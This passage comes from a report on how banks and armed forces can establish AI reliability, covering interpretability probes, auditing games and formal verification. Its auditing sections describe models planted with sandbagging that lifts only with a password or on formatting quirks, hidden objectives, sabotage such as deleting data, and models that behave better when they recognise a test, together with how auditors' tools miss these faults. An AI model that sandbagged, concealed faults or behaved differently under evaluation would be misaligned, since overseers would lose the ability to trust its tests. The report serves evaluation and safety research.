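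The list of features that autoencoders find in a model may be incomplete. Tripathy and Buckmann searched four layers of Gemma-3-12B with ready-made autoencoders and found no features related to race, even though steering had shown that the activations contained a racial signal. The signal may be spread across many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small. A validator who relied on the list of features would have wrongly concluded that the activations contained no racial signal.

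Karvonen and Marks had slightly more success. In an exploratory test, models with more active features for race or gender tended to show more bias later under realistic prompts. But they tested only a few models and warn that they could have picked out a pattern by chance. They also could not consistently predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

### A "brain scan" of financial forecasts

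Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, adapted an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B to finance. Its 131,072 features also cover unrelated subjects such as cooking and sport. They generated example texts on 46 economic topics and kept the 7,278 features that responded most strongly and selectively to a single topic.

The researchers had the model read *Wall Street Journal* articles and predict whether each would raise or lower a measure such as employment. To estimate how much a feature contributed to a prediction, they multiplied its activation at each token by the corresponding gradient and summed the products. The active features changed with the question. For an article about BNY Mellon cutting jobs and losing an investment-fund client, a question about the stock market mainly activated features for passive investing and equity markets,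 while a question about employment activated features for human resources.

Chen and colleagues report that these contributions differed markedly from the reasons the model gave for its answers, and conclude that its explanations are an unreliable guide to how it reached those answers. This agrees with the hiring study, where the written reasoning never mentioned race. Some of the mismatch could come from errors in the scan, because the topic labels depend on texts written by a language model and a gradient describes only the effect of a small change.

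Steering provides more direct evidence about the features. When the researchers told the model to be more risk-averse, many unrelated features changed too. In one test, the model chose between two equally risky projects, one of which was worth more. A risk-averse investor should still choose the more valuable project, but as the instruction became stronger, the model eventually switched to the less valuable one. When the researchers instead raised the risk-aversion feature directly, the model chose correctly at every strength they tried.

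The researchers also used steering to correct errors. For the 2008 financial crisis, the model predicted a rise in short-term US government interest rates, while professional forecasters had expected a fall. Raising a feature linked to central-bank bond buying reversed the model's prediction. In a separate test, lowering a feature for positive sentiment made the model less optimistic about company news. This raised the Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of a portfolio based on the model's judgements from 4.24 to 4.51, whereas telling the model to be less optimistic reduced it.

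The interest-rate correction is weak evidence of greater reliability, because the researchers knew the error before they chose the feature. The gain in the portfolio test was also small, and a model may have learned during training what happened to the companies in old news. A bank would need to choose the feature and its strength in advance, then test them on news published after the model was trained.

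### One neuron that changes investment decisions

A model's bias towards buying sometimes comes from the text it reads. For *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) collected 8,868 reports by share analysts, who recommended buying in 72 per cent of them and selling in only 0.3 per cent. GPT-5 gave the same rating as the analyst 94.6 per cent of the time when the report stated that rating, and 87.4 per cent of the time when the researchers deleted the sentence stating it. Even with the analyst's rating in the text, the models correctly predicted the share's later performance only about 33 per cent of the time, less than the 40 per cent they would have achieved by always answering "neutral".

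Other leans remain even when the evidence is balanced. Park and colleagues tested five open models on 427 shares, giving them equal numbers of matched positive and negative statements about each company and allowing only "buy" or "sell" as an answer. They measured the lean with the score

(buy − sell) / (buy + sell)

A score of 1 means the model always buys, −1 means it always sells, and 0 means it buys and sells equally often. Qwen3-8B scored 0.575, so it bought about 79 per cent of the time.

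The researchers looked in each model for a single neuron that could control this score. They used gradients to find neurons that strongly affected the choice between buying and selling. They used half of the shares to work out how much to add to each candidate neuron's activation to produce a given score, and the other half to check that the same amount still worked. The last column of the table shows a simpler remedy, which was to prompt the model to weigh the evidence evenly after telling it either its measured bias or that it had none.

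| Model | Original score | Score with neuron adjusted | Decisions changed by the neuron | Score with prompt instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.575 | −0.010 | 29.6% | 0.492 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.623 | −0.026 | 32.5% | −0.546 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.095 | 0.010 | 21.1% | 0.673 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0% | 0.856 |
| Mistral-24B | −0.029 | −0.029 | 0% | 1.000 |

Gemma and Mistral were already close to neutral, so the researchers did not modify the neurons in either model. The prompt made both models much more inclined to buy, even though it stated that they had no strong lean. One of the two other prompt-based remedies, hiding the company's name, brought Llama's score to 0.003 but raised Mistral's to 0.650.

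The DeepSeek result shows that a model's average score can stay nearly the same while many of its individual recommendations to a fund manager change. Lowering the score from 0.095 to 0.010 required a net switch of only about 4 per cent of decisions from buying to selling, but 21 per cent of decisions changed. Roughly 13 per cent must therefore have switched from buying to selling and 8 per cent the other way.

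Park and colleagues also ran seven benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, reading and finance, at three settings of the neuron. The largest fall was 1.6 percentage points, and no fall was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With the neuron set to neutral, Qwen3-8B's score fell by 1.1 points on general knowledge and 0.35 on financial calculations. Two versions of the model could therefore have nearly identical benchmark scores and still give different answers on almost a third of balanced investment decisions.

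The benchmarks can be valid and still miss this bias, because they contain only questions with right answers. The investment test uses balanced evidence, for which neither choice is clearly right, and bias has the most influence in such close cases. A bank that replaces one model with another of equal benchmark accuracy should therefore also compare their decisions on close cases like those it handles.

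The experiment also doesn't prove that the chosen neuron caused the original lean. Park and colleagues added a constant to the neuron's activation, which can counteract a lean that arises elsewhere. Gemma and Mistral had almost no lean, yet each contained a neuron that could make it buy or sell nearly all the time. In Qwen3-8B, at least four neurons could each move the score across its entire range. Swapping in activation values from other ordinary text, as described earlier, would be a better test of cause.

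The right setting also depended on the task. Adding −11.44 to Qwen's neuron made the model neutral in the main test, but an adjustment of −34.42 was needed when the model searched company earnings calls for its own evidence. The −34.42 adjustment also increased the share of searches for negative information by 88 per cent relative to the original model. It therefore affected which evidence the model found as well as its final decision, so a bank would have to recalibrate and test the adjustment for each use.

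### Uneven errors in military recognition systems

For a recognition system, the main concern is whether it fails more often on some populations or in some regions. The best-known evidence comes from civilian systems. In *Gender Shades*, a study that Karvonen and Marks cite, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, but were at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. These figures show that a product on sale can have much higher error rates for some groups than for others, but they cannot be applied to a military system, because the programs are now old and did not identify individuals or select targets.

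Differences between regions can bias a model as much as differences between populations. The radar network described earlier recognised most vehicles in familiar scenes but fewer than a quarter in new ones. If an armed force trains a recogniser mostly on images from one region, the model may misidentify civilians elsewhere more often, even though it receives no information about nationality or ethnicity. Armed forces publish few error rates of this kind, so outsiders can rarely check whether this happens.

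Measuring differences in failure rate between regions takes many tests. A tester who needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 needs about 30,000 to make the same claim for each of ten regions. The model is often most likely to fail in the regions with the fewest images.

Internal edits are harder to use on image recognisers than on hiring models. A researcher can change the name on a CV and nothing else, but two real images from different regions also differ in terrain, buildings, vehicles and light. A direction that separates them in the activations will mix all of these differences, and removing it could delete information that the recogniser needs. Artificial images could isolate one difference at a time, if the recogniser handles them as it would real ones. Language models that propose targets are easier to examine, because an evaluator can change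 the place names or personal names in an intelligence report and check whether the ranking changes.

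## Whether inside access finds faults that testing misses

Probes, causal tracing and internal edits all need access to a model's activations or weights, which suppliers of commercial models often withhold. A bank or an armed force that negotiates for this access has to spend money and time and take security precautions. This is worthwhile only if the access reveals faults that output tests would have missed.

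### The argument over access

An evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs and has to guess which will reveal a fault. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such guesses are a poor way to find failures that ordinary test sets miss, such as those caused by a planted trigger. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's outputs on the test cases without removing the underlying fault. A customer who sees only a product's final output cannot tell whether the model behaved well or a separate filter caught its mistake.

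An evaluator who has the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, examine how the model reaches its outputs, and retrain it slightly to see whether it has abilities it did not show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the training data, the documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. To protect trade secrets, a supplier could let auditors run any computation on the model but not copy its weights.

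Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues on philosophical grounds that statistics alone cannot establish reliability. An evaluator can estimate errors from data when their statistical distribution is known, but estimating errors that come from unrepresentative data or a wrong model requires further assumptions. Infinitely many models fit any set of results and make different predictions about new cases, so the results cannot determine which model to trust. In established sciences, background theory helps researchers judge which assumptions are reasonable. Scorzato argues that deep networks are too complex for anyone to assess their assumptions this way, and that interpretability is therefore a precondition for judging reliability.

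This argument has less force when the test cases match those in use. If a bank draws 3,000 independent applications at random from those it receives and judges every output correctly, the bound on the failure rate holds whatever happens inside the model. Scorzato's objection applies once conditions change, because the test results don't show which of many possible rules the model learned. He defines interpretability by a model's complexity, regardless of the skill of the person examining it, so his argument supports using a simple, readable credit model more directly than it supports attaching a probe to a large network.

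On the other side, Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor can attribute an output definitively to the system, whereas other evidence is less conclusive. In the mortgage study described earlier, for example, Gemma's activations contained a racial signal, but its approval rates for the two groups were almost equal. Output tests also cost less, expose no trade secrets and still work after the developer changes the model. Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least output access, but they accept that this is sometimes not enough, for instance when a court needs to know whether the developer followed good practice.

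To decide how much more access an auditor needs, some researchers treat an audit as a statistical test that starts with a presumption, as a court case does. If the law presumes that a lender's model is fair, the regulator needs enough access to prove that it isn't. The zero-failure test described earlier instead presumes that the model is unacceptable until enough test runs without a failure make that implausible, so the supplier has to provide the evidence.

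Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hopes for much more from inside access. Developers currently find jailbreaks only by trial and error, but he suggests that looking inside a model might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. He also writes that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses, because developers cannot fully set limits on its behaviour. Opacity has not kept language models out of war, however, since they are used in Maven.

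In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why his team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now prefers methods whose benefits it can measure on current ones. He once believed that interpretability could provide highly reliable safeguards for AI far more capable than today's, but now doubts that either interpretability or output testing will. Interpretability tools miss features and explain only part of what a model does, and researchers have no known correct answers to check the results against. Signs of deception found inside a model are informative, but a tool may find none simply because it missed them.

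He still regards interpretability as a useful layer of defence if its mistakes differ from those of other checks. Suppose output tests miss 20 per cent of faults and a probe misses 50 per cent. If the misses are unrelated, both will miss 10 per cent of faults. If the probe catches only faults that the tests also catch, 20 per cent will still be missed, the same as with the tests alone.

### Looking for planted faults

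Researchers can compare methods for finding faults by planting one in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams examine a language model trained to exploit flaws in how it was scored and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. One technique tried was to make the model write the user's next message, which can reveal things it has learned to leave out of its own replies. Four teams are too few to rank the techniques, and the exercise included no models without a planted fault, so it could not measure false alarms.

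*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the British government's AI Security Institute's own game, which included sound models. Builders prepared five language models, two of which were sandbagging, or performing below their real ability, and three or four auditors had to identify those two. Sandbagging matters most when an evaluator wants to know whether a model has dangerous abilities, but many other faults could go undetected in the same way if a model behaves well under one condition and badly under another.

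The builders trained one model, Cedar, to imitate a much weaker model unless its input began with a password. Another, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and did 13 percentage points better on them when the software indented its list of available tools by two spaces instead of the usual four. If a buyer's software formats inputs differently from the tester's, the model could likewise perform at a level that nobody has measured.

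The builders also gave two sound models harmless oddities. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The third sound model, Yew, was a copy, with added layers that do nothing, of the small model the auditors had received as a trusted reference. The table gives the auditors' estimated probability that each model was sandbagging, before and after they could train the models.

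| Model | Actual behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

In 160 hours without training the models, the auditors classified one of the five correctly. They raised three false alarms and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. The auditors had to state high probabilities to win, so Taylor and colleagues suspect that they exaggerated theirs.

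The auditors relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because a weaker model would make the same kind, while harmless oddities in the models that weren't faulty looked suspicious. The auditors even distrusted Yew, which was the same model as their reference, because they had expected it to be more capable.

Deception probes gave a better indication, with clearly raised scores on Cedar across many tasks and no pattern as consistent on any other model. But double negatives also raised the scores, and the probes failed on Oak. The auditors could not establish whether the probes were detecting deception, so they gave them little weight. After the game, when the answers were known, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders, probes for sandbagging and random changes to the weights. They found no strong evidence that any of these would have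 won the game.

The auditors exposed Cedar by repeatedly training it on a single correct answer from each of several tasks. Its scores rose so much that it must already have had the ability. But Baobab also gained 10 points on difficult science questions after training, so it remained under suspicion. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its hacking, so the auditors wrongly became less suspicious of it. They ran out of time to train it on a hacking exercise, and when the researchers later did so, its score rose by about 35 points.

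Retraining was therefore more useful in this game than reading activations, another technique that Casper and colleagues want auditors to have. Retraining on one example from the affected task also restored full performance in both sandbagging models. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this routinely, because removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it. A supplier could offer customers this kind of training without handing over the weights. But the game had only one team of auditors and a few models, so it gives no reliable detection rate.

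### Comparing tools on 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with a software agent so they could repeat the search thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which produced 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses about the planted behaviour at the end of each search and succeeded if any of them was right.

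| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts of standard test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

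None of the three best tools reads activations. Each uses a second language model to write many varied prompts, and without this help the agent did no better than with ordinary chat. The agent often failed to use the tools, or used them badly. The three best tools do need more control than an ordinary chat service provides, because the user has to remove the chat format or write the start of the model's reply. A buyer who cannot get the weights could still ask for that control.

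Five of the tools read or altered activations. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

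A sparse autoencoder sometimes provided a useful clue. On one version of the model, the agent found a planted scepticism towards laws regulating AI in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. It succeeded in 8 runs with the autoencoder, because features related to AI regulation gave the agent a topic to ask about. But it succeeded in 15 runs when the model continued raw text from automatic prompts. In another model, trained to cheat on programming tests by writing in the expected answers, the autoencoder found features for programming competitions, but the agent still asked only general questions about coding. Steering towards honesty was harmful because the altered models often produced false confessions.

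The success rates do not account for false alarms. Every model had a planted fault, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A bank that received ten suspected faults for every model, including sound ones, would have to investigate them all. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may make better use of the tools.

Automated conversations can reveal a fault without tools for inspecting the model's internals if the model doesn't hide the fault well. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent holding hundreds of conversations at once found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but not to conceal it. They mixed these with two sound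 versions and had an automated agent generate about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who read the results classified all five models correctly within two hours.

The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they barely changed an average over thousands of conversations. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations for two hours.

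### Checking whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test

Developers also use internal evidence to judge how far they can trust their own tests. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic frequently uses tools that read a model's activations for its system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. Recent cards include claims that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate, and that a model knew its clean-up code was concealing misbehaviour. The tools can also indicate that a model has recognised a test.

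A developer can use steering to test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The developer finds a direction in the activations that separates tests from real use, suppresses it and runs the same tests again. Suppose the model misbehaves in 2 of 1,000 tests at first, and in 20 of 1,000 with the direction suppressed. If an equally large change in a random direction leaves the count near 2, recognising the test probably improved the model's behaviour, so the original rate of 0.2 per cent probably understates how often the model would misbehave in real use.

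The higher figure of 2 per cent is not a reliable forecast either, because steering can itself create faults. If the count had stayed at 2, that would have meant either that recognition made no difference or that the steering failed to suppress it. Nanda supports his team's change of direction by citing Anthropic's work on this problem in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

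Other claims in system cards rest on reading activations without changing them. Karvonen and colleagues tested how much such readings help explain behaviour that nobody planted, such as a coding error that Google's Gemma apparently made because of misleading parameter names. For each behaviour, software edited the prompt in several ways, collected 30 answers to each version and recorded whether the behaviour changed. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted the effect of an edit. Some saw only the original conversation, while others could also use one of three tools for reading activations.

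None of the tools improved the predictions, although all three had helped in earlier games with planted faults. This held for two target models and three families of predicting agent. The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the conversation. The tools almost never indicated that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour.

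Many claims about what a model "knew" imply a cause. A model's apparent belief that a bypass was legitimate, for example, is reassuring only if the model would not have attempted the bypass without that belief. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat such claims as only suggestive unless an experiment supports them. They add that most case studies in system cards don't compare the internal evidence with what a reader could conclude from the transcript alone, so it is generally unclear how much the inspection tools contributed. Most of the behaviours they tested were simpler than those in system cards, and the tools may do better on the more complex ones. But several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which uses these tools, so they had no obvious motive to find them unhelpful.

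### How planted faults differ from natural ones

The contrast between these results and the earlier games suggests that internal tools may work better on planted faults than on natural ones, though predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding an unknown fault. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow retraining changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. A fault that develops during general training may be spread more widely and be harder to see, which could explain the difference.

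Planted faults can also be unusually hard to find. The builders in the British game directly trained Cedar to underperform, so it didn't need to plan this in its written reasoning. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that did need to plan its sandbagging might reveal it in that reasoning. They also warn that natural sandbagging might be harder to remove by retraining than Cedar's was. The games may therefore understate the value of reading a model's reasoning and overstate the value of retraining.

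Target recognisers and credit scorers also differ from the models in these games, which were all language models. Because recognisers and scorers cannot hold a conversation, the three best tools in AuditBench cannot be used on them. Their most common faults also involve no concealment. Output tests alone revealed one such fault, reliance on the background of a radar image.

A bank could run a similar game on credit models, which are small enough to train in large numbers. It could plant a hidden trigger or a misleading input in some and leave others sound, then give one team only the outputs, another the weights, and a third the weights and training data. As in the test of a monitor, a team would have to find the fault in every one of at least 29 faulty models to show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten. It would also have to check at least 29 sound models without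 a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that it wrongly flags fewer than one in ten.

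## Mathematical proof and fixed limits around a model

Testing always leaves some inputs untried, and tools that inspect a model can miss faults. Two other kinds of evidence, formal verification and fixed limits, avoid these problems. Formal verification proves that every input in a defined region gives an output in a permitted set, so it doesn't depend on a sample. A fixed limit is a rule that simpler software enforces on the model's behaviour, so the limit works even if nobody understands the model.

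### A proof for a small network

A verifier needs the network's weights, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. Suppose a toy recogniser receives the brightness of two patches of an image, x₁ and x₂, and calculates

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

y = h₁ − h₂

It answers "tank" if y is positive and "lorry" otherwise. For brightnesses of 0.6 and 0.3, y is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the answer is "tank". To check whether small changes in brightness could alter this answer, the verifier works out the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take, layer by layer:

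| Quantity | Brightness changes by up to 0.05 | Brightness changes by up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.48 to 0.72 |
| x₂ | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.18 to 0.42 |
| h₁ | 0.75 to 1.05 | 0.54 to 1.26 |
| h₂ | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.16 to 0.64 |
| y | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.10 to 1.10 |

h₁ is lowest when x₁ is lowest and x₂ is highest, and y is lowest when h₁ is lowest and h₂ is highest. For changes of up to 0.05, y cannot fall below 0.25, which proves that the answer stays "tank" for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

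For changes of up to 0.12, the bounds are inconclusive. They are too pessimistic, because h₁ is lowest when x₁ is 0.48 and h₂ is highest when x₁ is 0.72, and x₁ cannot be both. The verifier can split the region at x₁ = 0.60 and repeat the calculation for each half. The lowest values of y are then 0.02 and 0.14, so the answer is "tank" throughout. If the brightness could change by 0.2, splitting would not prove the rule, because inputs of 0.4 and 0.5 give y = −0.1, which is a counterexample (a specific input that breaks the rule).

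Verifiers can also split the problem into cases by whether each unit passes on its total or zero. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a practical tool has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied this kind of proof to prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. The system's developers had stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which 45 small networks could replace using less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 units. It receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

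Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the zero-failure bound, even a perfect record in that many independent encounters would support only a failure rate below about 1 in 500,000. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in defined situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They also proved a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 networks, but their attempts on four others timed out. The work on this second property took about four and a half days of computing.

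The researchers also found counterexamples. One network gave advice that differed from the original table, and its developers planned to retrain it. Another property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later decided the behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. A counterexample can therefore reveal a badly chosen rule as well as a faulty network. A proof covers only the network, so it gives no protection if a sensor reports the wrong distance.

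### How large a network current tools can handle

The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard exercise in an annual competition, whose latest results Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had these results on five of the benchmarks:

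| Networks | Adjustable values | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photograph classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Large photograph classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

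The difficulty depends on the network's design and the size of the region as well as the number of values. Some of the checks on the largest network changed only a single pixel. Transformers, the design that most language models use, are harder to verify. The ones in this benchmark had only two or three layers, and language models are far larger than any network in the table. The benchmark's organisers had removed most images with known counterexamples and those that were easy to verify, so 123 out of 200 isn't the success rate for ordinary images. Another tool reported proofs for all 200, but false proofs would be hard to detect because the benchmark has almost no known counterexamples.

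Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it may become less accurate. One such network labelled 83.5 per cent of small photographs correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the label would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A version trained to tolerate changes of 8/255 labelled 57.2 per cent correctly, with proofs for 35.5 per cent. Each proof covers one test image and small changes to it, so a new image needs its own proof. The share of new images that will have one is an estimate from a sample.

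The verification tools make mistakes. Eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or unsupported. One entrant gave 955 such answers, partly because of a late bug, and the winner gave one. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds its numbers. Ladner and colleagues want every tool to eventually produce a proof that other software can check.

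### What can be written as a property

ACAS Xu suits verification because its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can define "close and directly ahead" as ranges of numbers. Verifying that a network correctly identifies tanks would require a formula that determines whether any given grid of pixel values shows a tank. Nobody has such a formula, and if one existed, it could replace the network.

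"A small change in brightness does not alter the label" needs no definition of a tank, because it starts from one image and the network's own answer:

label(x₁ + c, …, xₙ + c) = label(x₁, …, xₙ) for every c between −δ and δ

Verifiers usually check a stricter version in which each pixel can change independently by up to δ. But if the network has mistaken a lorry for a tank, the proof shows only that it will make the same mistake when the light changes slightly.

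These proofs often cover only tiny changes to the input. One of the competition's benchmarks moves an indoor robot's camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre, while the Air Force recogniser described earlier failed when the view changed from an angle to almost directly overhead. Even small changes can make an accurate network fail. For three traffic-sign networks, two of which classified more than 95 per cent of German test signs correctly, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of 45 checks and proved none of the other nine. These checks used only three images per network.

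Researchers can describe larger changes by attaching a second network that generates the camera image. In a benchmark based on an aircraft taxiing system, this network generates the image from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers representing the surroundings. The verifier can then cover a range of positions rather than a range of pixel values. Several tools settled all 60 checks, proving 59. The proofs apply to the generated images, which may differ from a real camera's.

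Properties are easier to write for credit models because each input has a meaning. A bank could try to prove that, within a stated range of applicants, one more missed payment never lowers the estimated risk. The competition includes similar checks on the networks that estimate the life of aircraft parts. A proof would exclude one kind of absurd rule but would not show that the forecasts are accurate.

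For text, the verifier again lacks a definition of the right answer. In the competition's text benchmark, a language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 adjustable values sorts the results. The verifier checks a box of numbers around reworded versions of a sentence. It examines the classifier but not the language model. A counterexample may also be a set of numbers that no real sentence would produce.

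### DARPA's search for guarantees

DARPA (2024), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wants guarantees for generative AI that current verifiers cannot provide. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* describes the AIQ programme, which is based on the hypothesis that mathematical theory, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do, and when and why it will do it. DARPA argues that quiz-like tests cannot support such a guarantee, because there is no reason to expect the same answers even after a simple rewording. According to NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, one group of teams develops the theory and another evaluates it at scale. Grantexec's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* adds that the guarantees should extend from specific problems to whole classes of problems.

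*Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, from the programme's contractor Kitware, describes software that generates new text and image tests, including deliberately difficult ones. Kitware planned to present this work at a research workshop in December 2025. The software could improve testing, but it does not provide a mathematical guarantee. A newer DARPA programme, CLARA, combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning for tasks such as military planning. Proposals were due by 17 April 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, and the first phase covers theory and early experiments. CLARA's plans also give a buyer no guarantee for a language model already in use.

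### A fallback that takes over

If nobody can prove that a network is safe, engineers can still limit what it does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a neural network that has not been proven safe may fly an aircraft. If a monitor detects that the aircraft is about to break a safety rule, it switches control to a simpler backup that engineers have verified. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps military jets from flying into the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

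Suppose this manoeuvre uses up to 400 metres of height, the aircraft is descending at 100 metres a second, and the monitor checks ten times a second. The aircraft can lose 10 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch to the manoeuvre before the aircraft falls below 410 metres. This calculation requires an accurate height reading and a sound model of the aircraft, but no knowledge of why the network made the aircraft descend. Unlike a probe, the monitor also needs no examples of past failures.

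In the traditional design, the backup keeps control permanently once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the network resume control and retrains it while the system runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup in advance by having software check safety during operation. In one of the paper's case studies, this method provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

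### Trading limits and Knight Capital

In finance, the usual fallback is to stop trading. A US rule adopted in 2010 requires brokers to have controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital limits, orders with an abnormal price or size, and apparent duplicates. Knight Capital, an American broker, lacked adequate controls of this kind when it lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The failure was in ordinary software, but a faulty deep-learning trading model could send unwanted orders just as quickly.

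The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, reports that a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The new code used a setting that, on that server, activated an old function. This function no longer tracked how much of each order it had completed. In 45 minutes, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares that it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold.

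Knight had some limits, but they did not stop the orders. One limit blocked orders priced more than 9.5 per cent away from the market, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million, but no software connected it to the order system. Staff had to watch a screen that did not show the limits, had no automatic alarm, and lagged when trading was heavy. While looking for the fault, they removed the new code from the other seven servers, which made the problem worse.

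If the total position of $6.65 billion had grown at a steady rate, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight lost about 7 per cent of the total, and 7 per cent of $2 million is about $140,000. A real cut-off would have been less exact, since some orders would already have been sent, but the loss would probably have been a tiny fraction of $460 million. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under the rule.

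### What a limit adds to a reliability claim

A limit bounds the harm that a failure can do, but not how often failures occur. If a trading model fails on a given day with probability p, and a cut-off keeps the loss from each day's failure to at most L, then

expected loss per day ≤ p × L

The cut-off sets L, but p still has to come from testing. Suppose a bank wants the expected loss from failures to stay below £10,000 a day. With a cut-off at £1 million, the bank must show with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails on fewer than 1 day in 100, which takes 299 days without a failure. If a failure could cost £100 million, the bank would have to show a rate below 1 in 10,000, which takes 29,956 days, or about 120 years of trading. The cut-off lets the bank meet its target with a level of reliability that testing can demonstrate, though it does not make the model more reliable.

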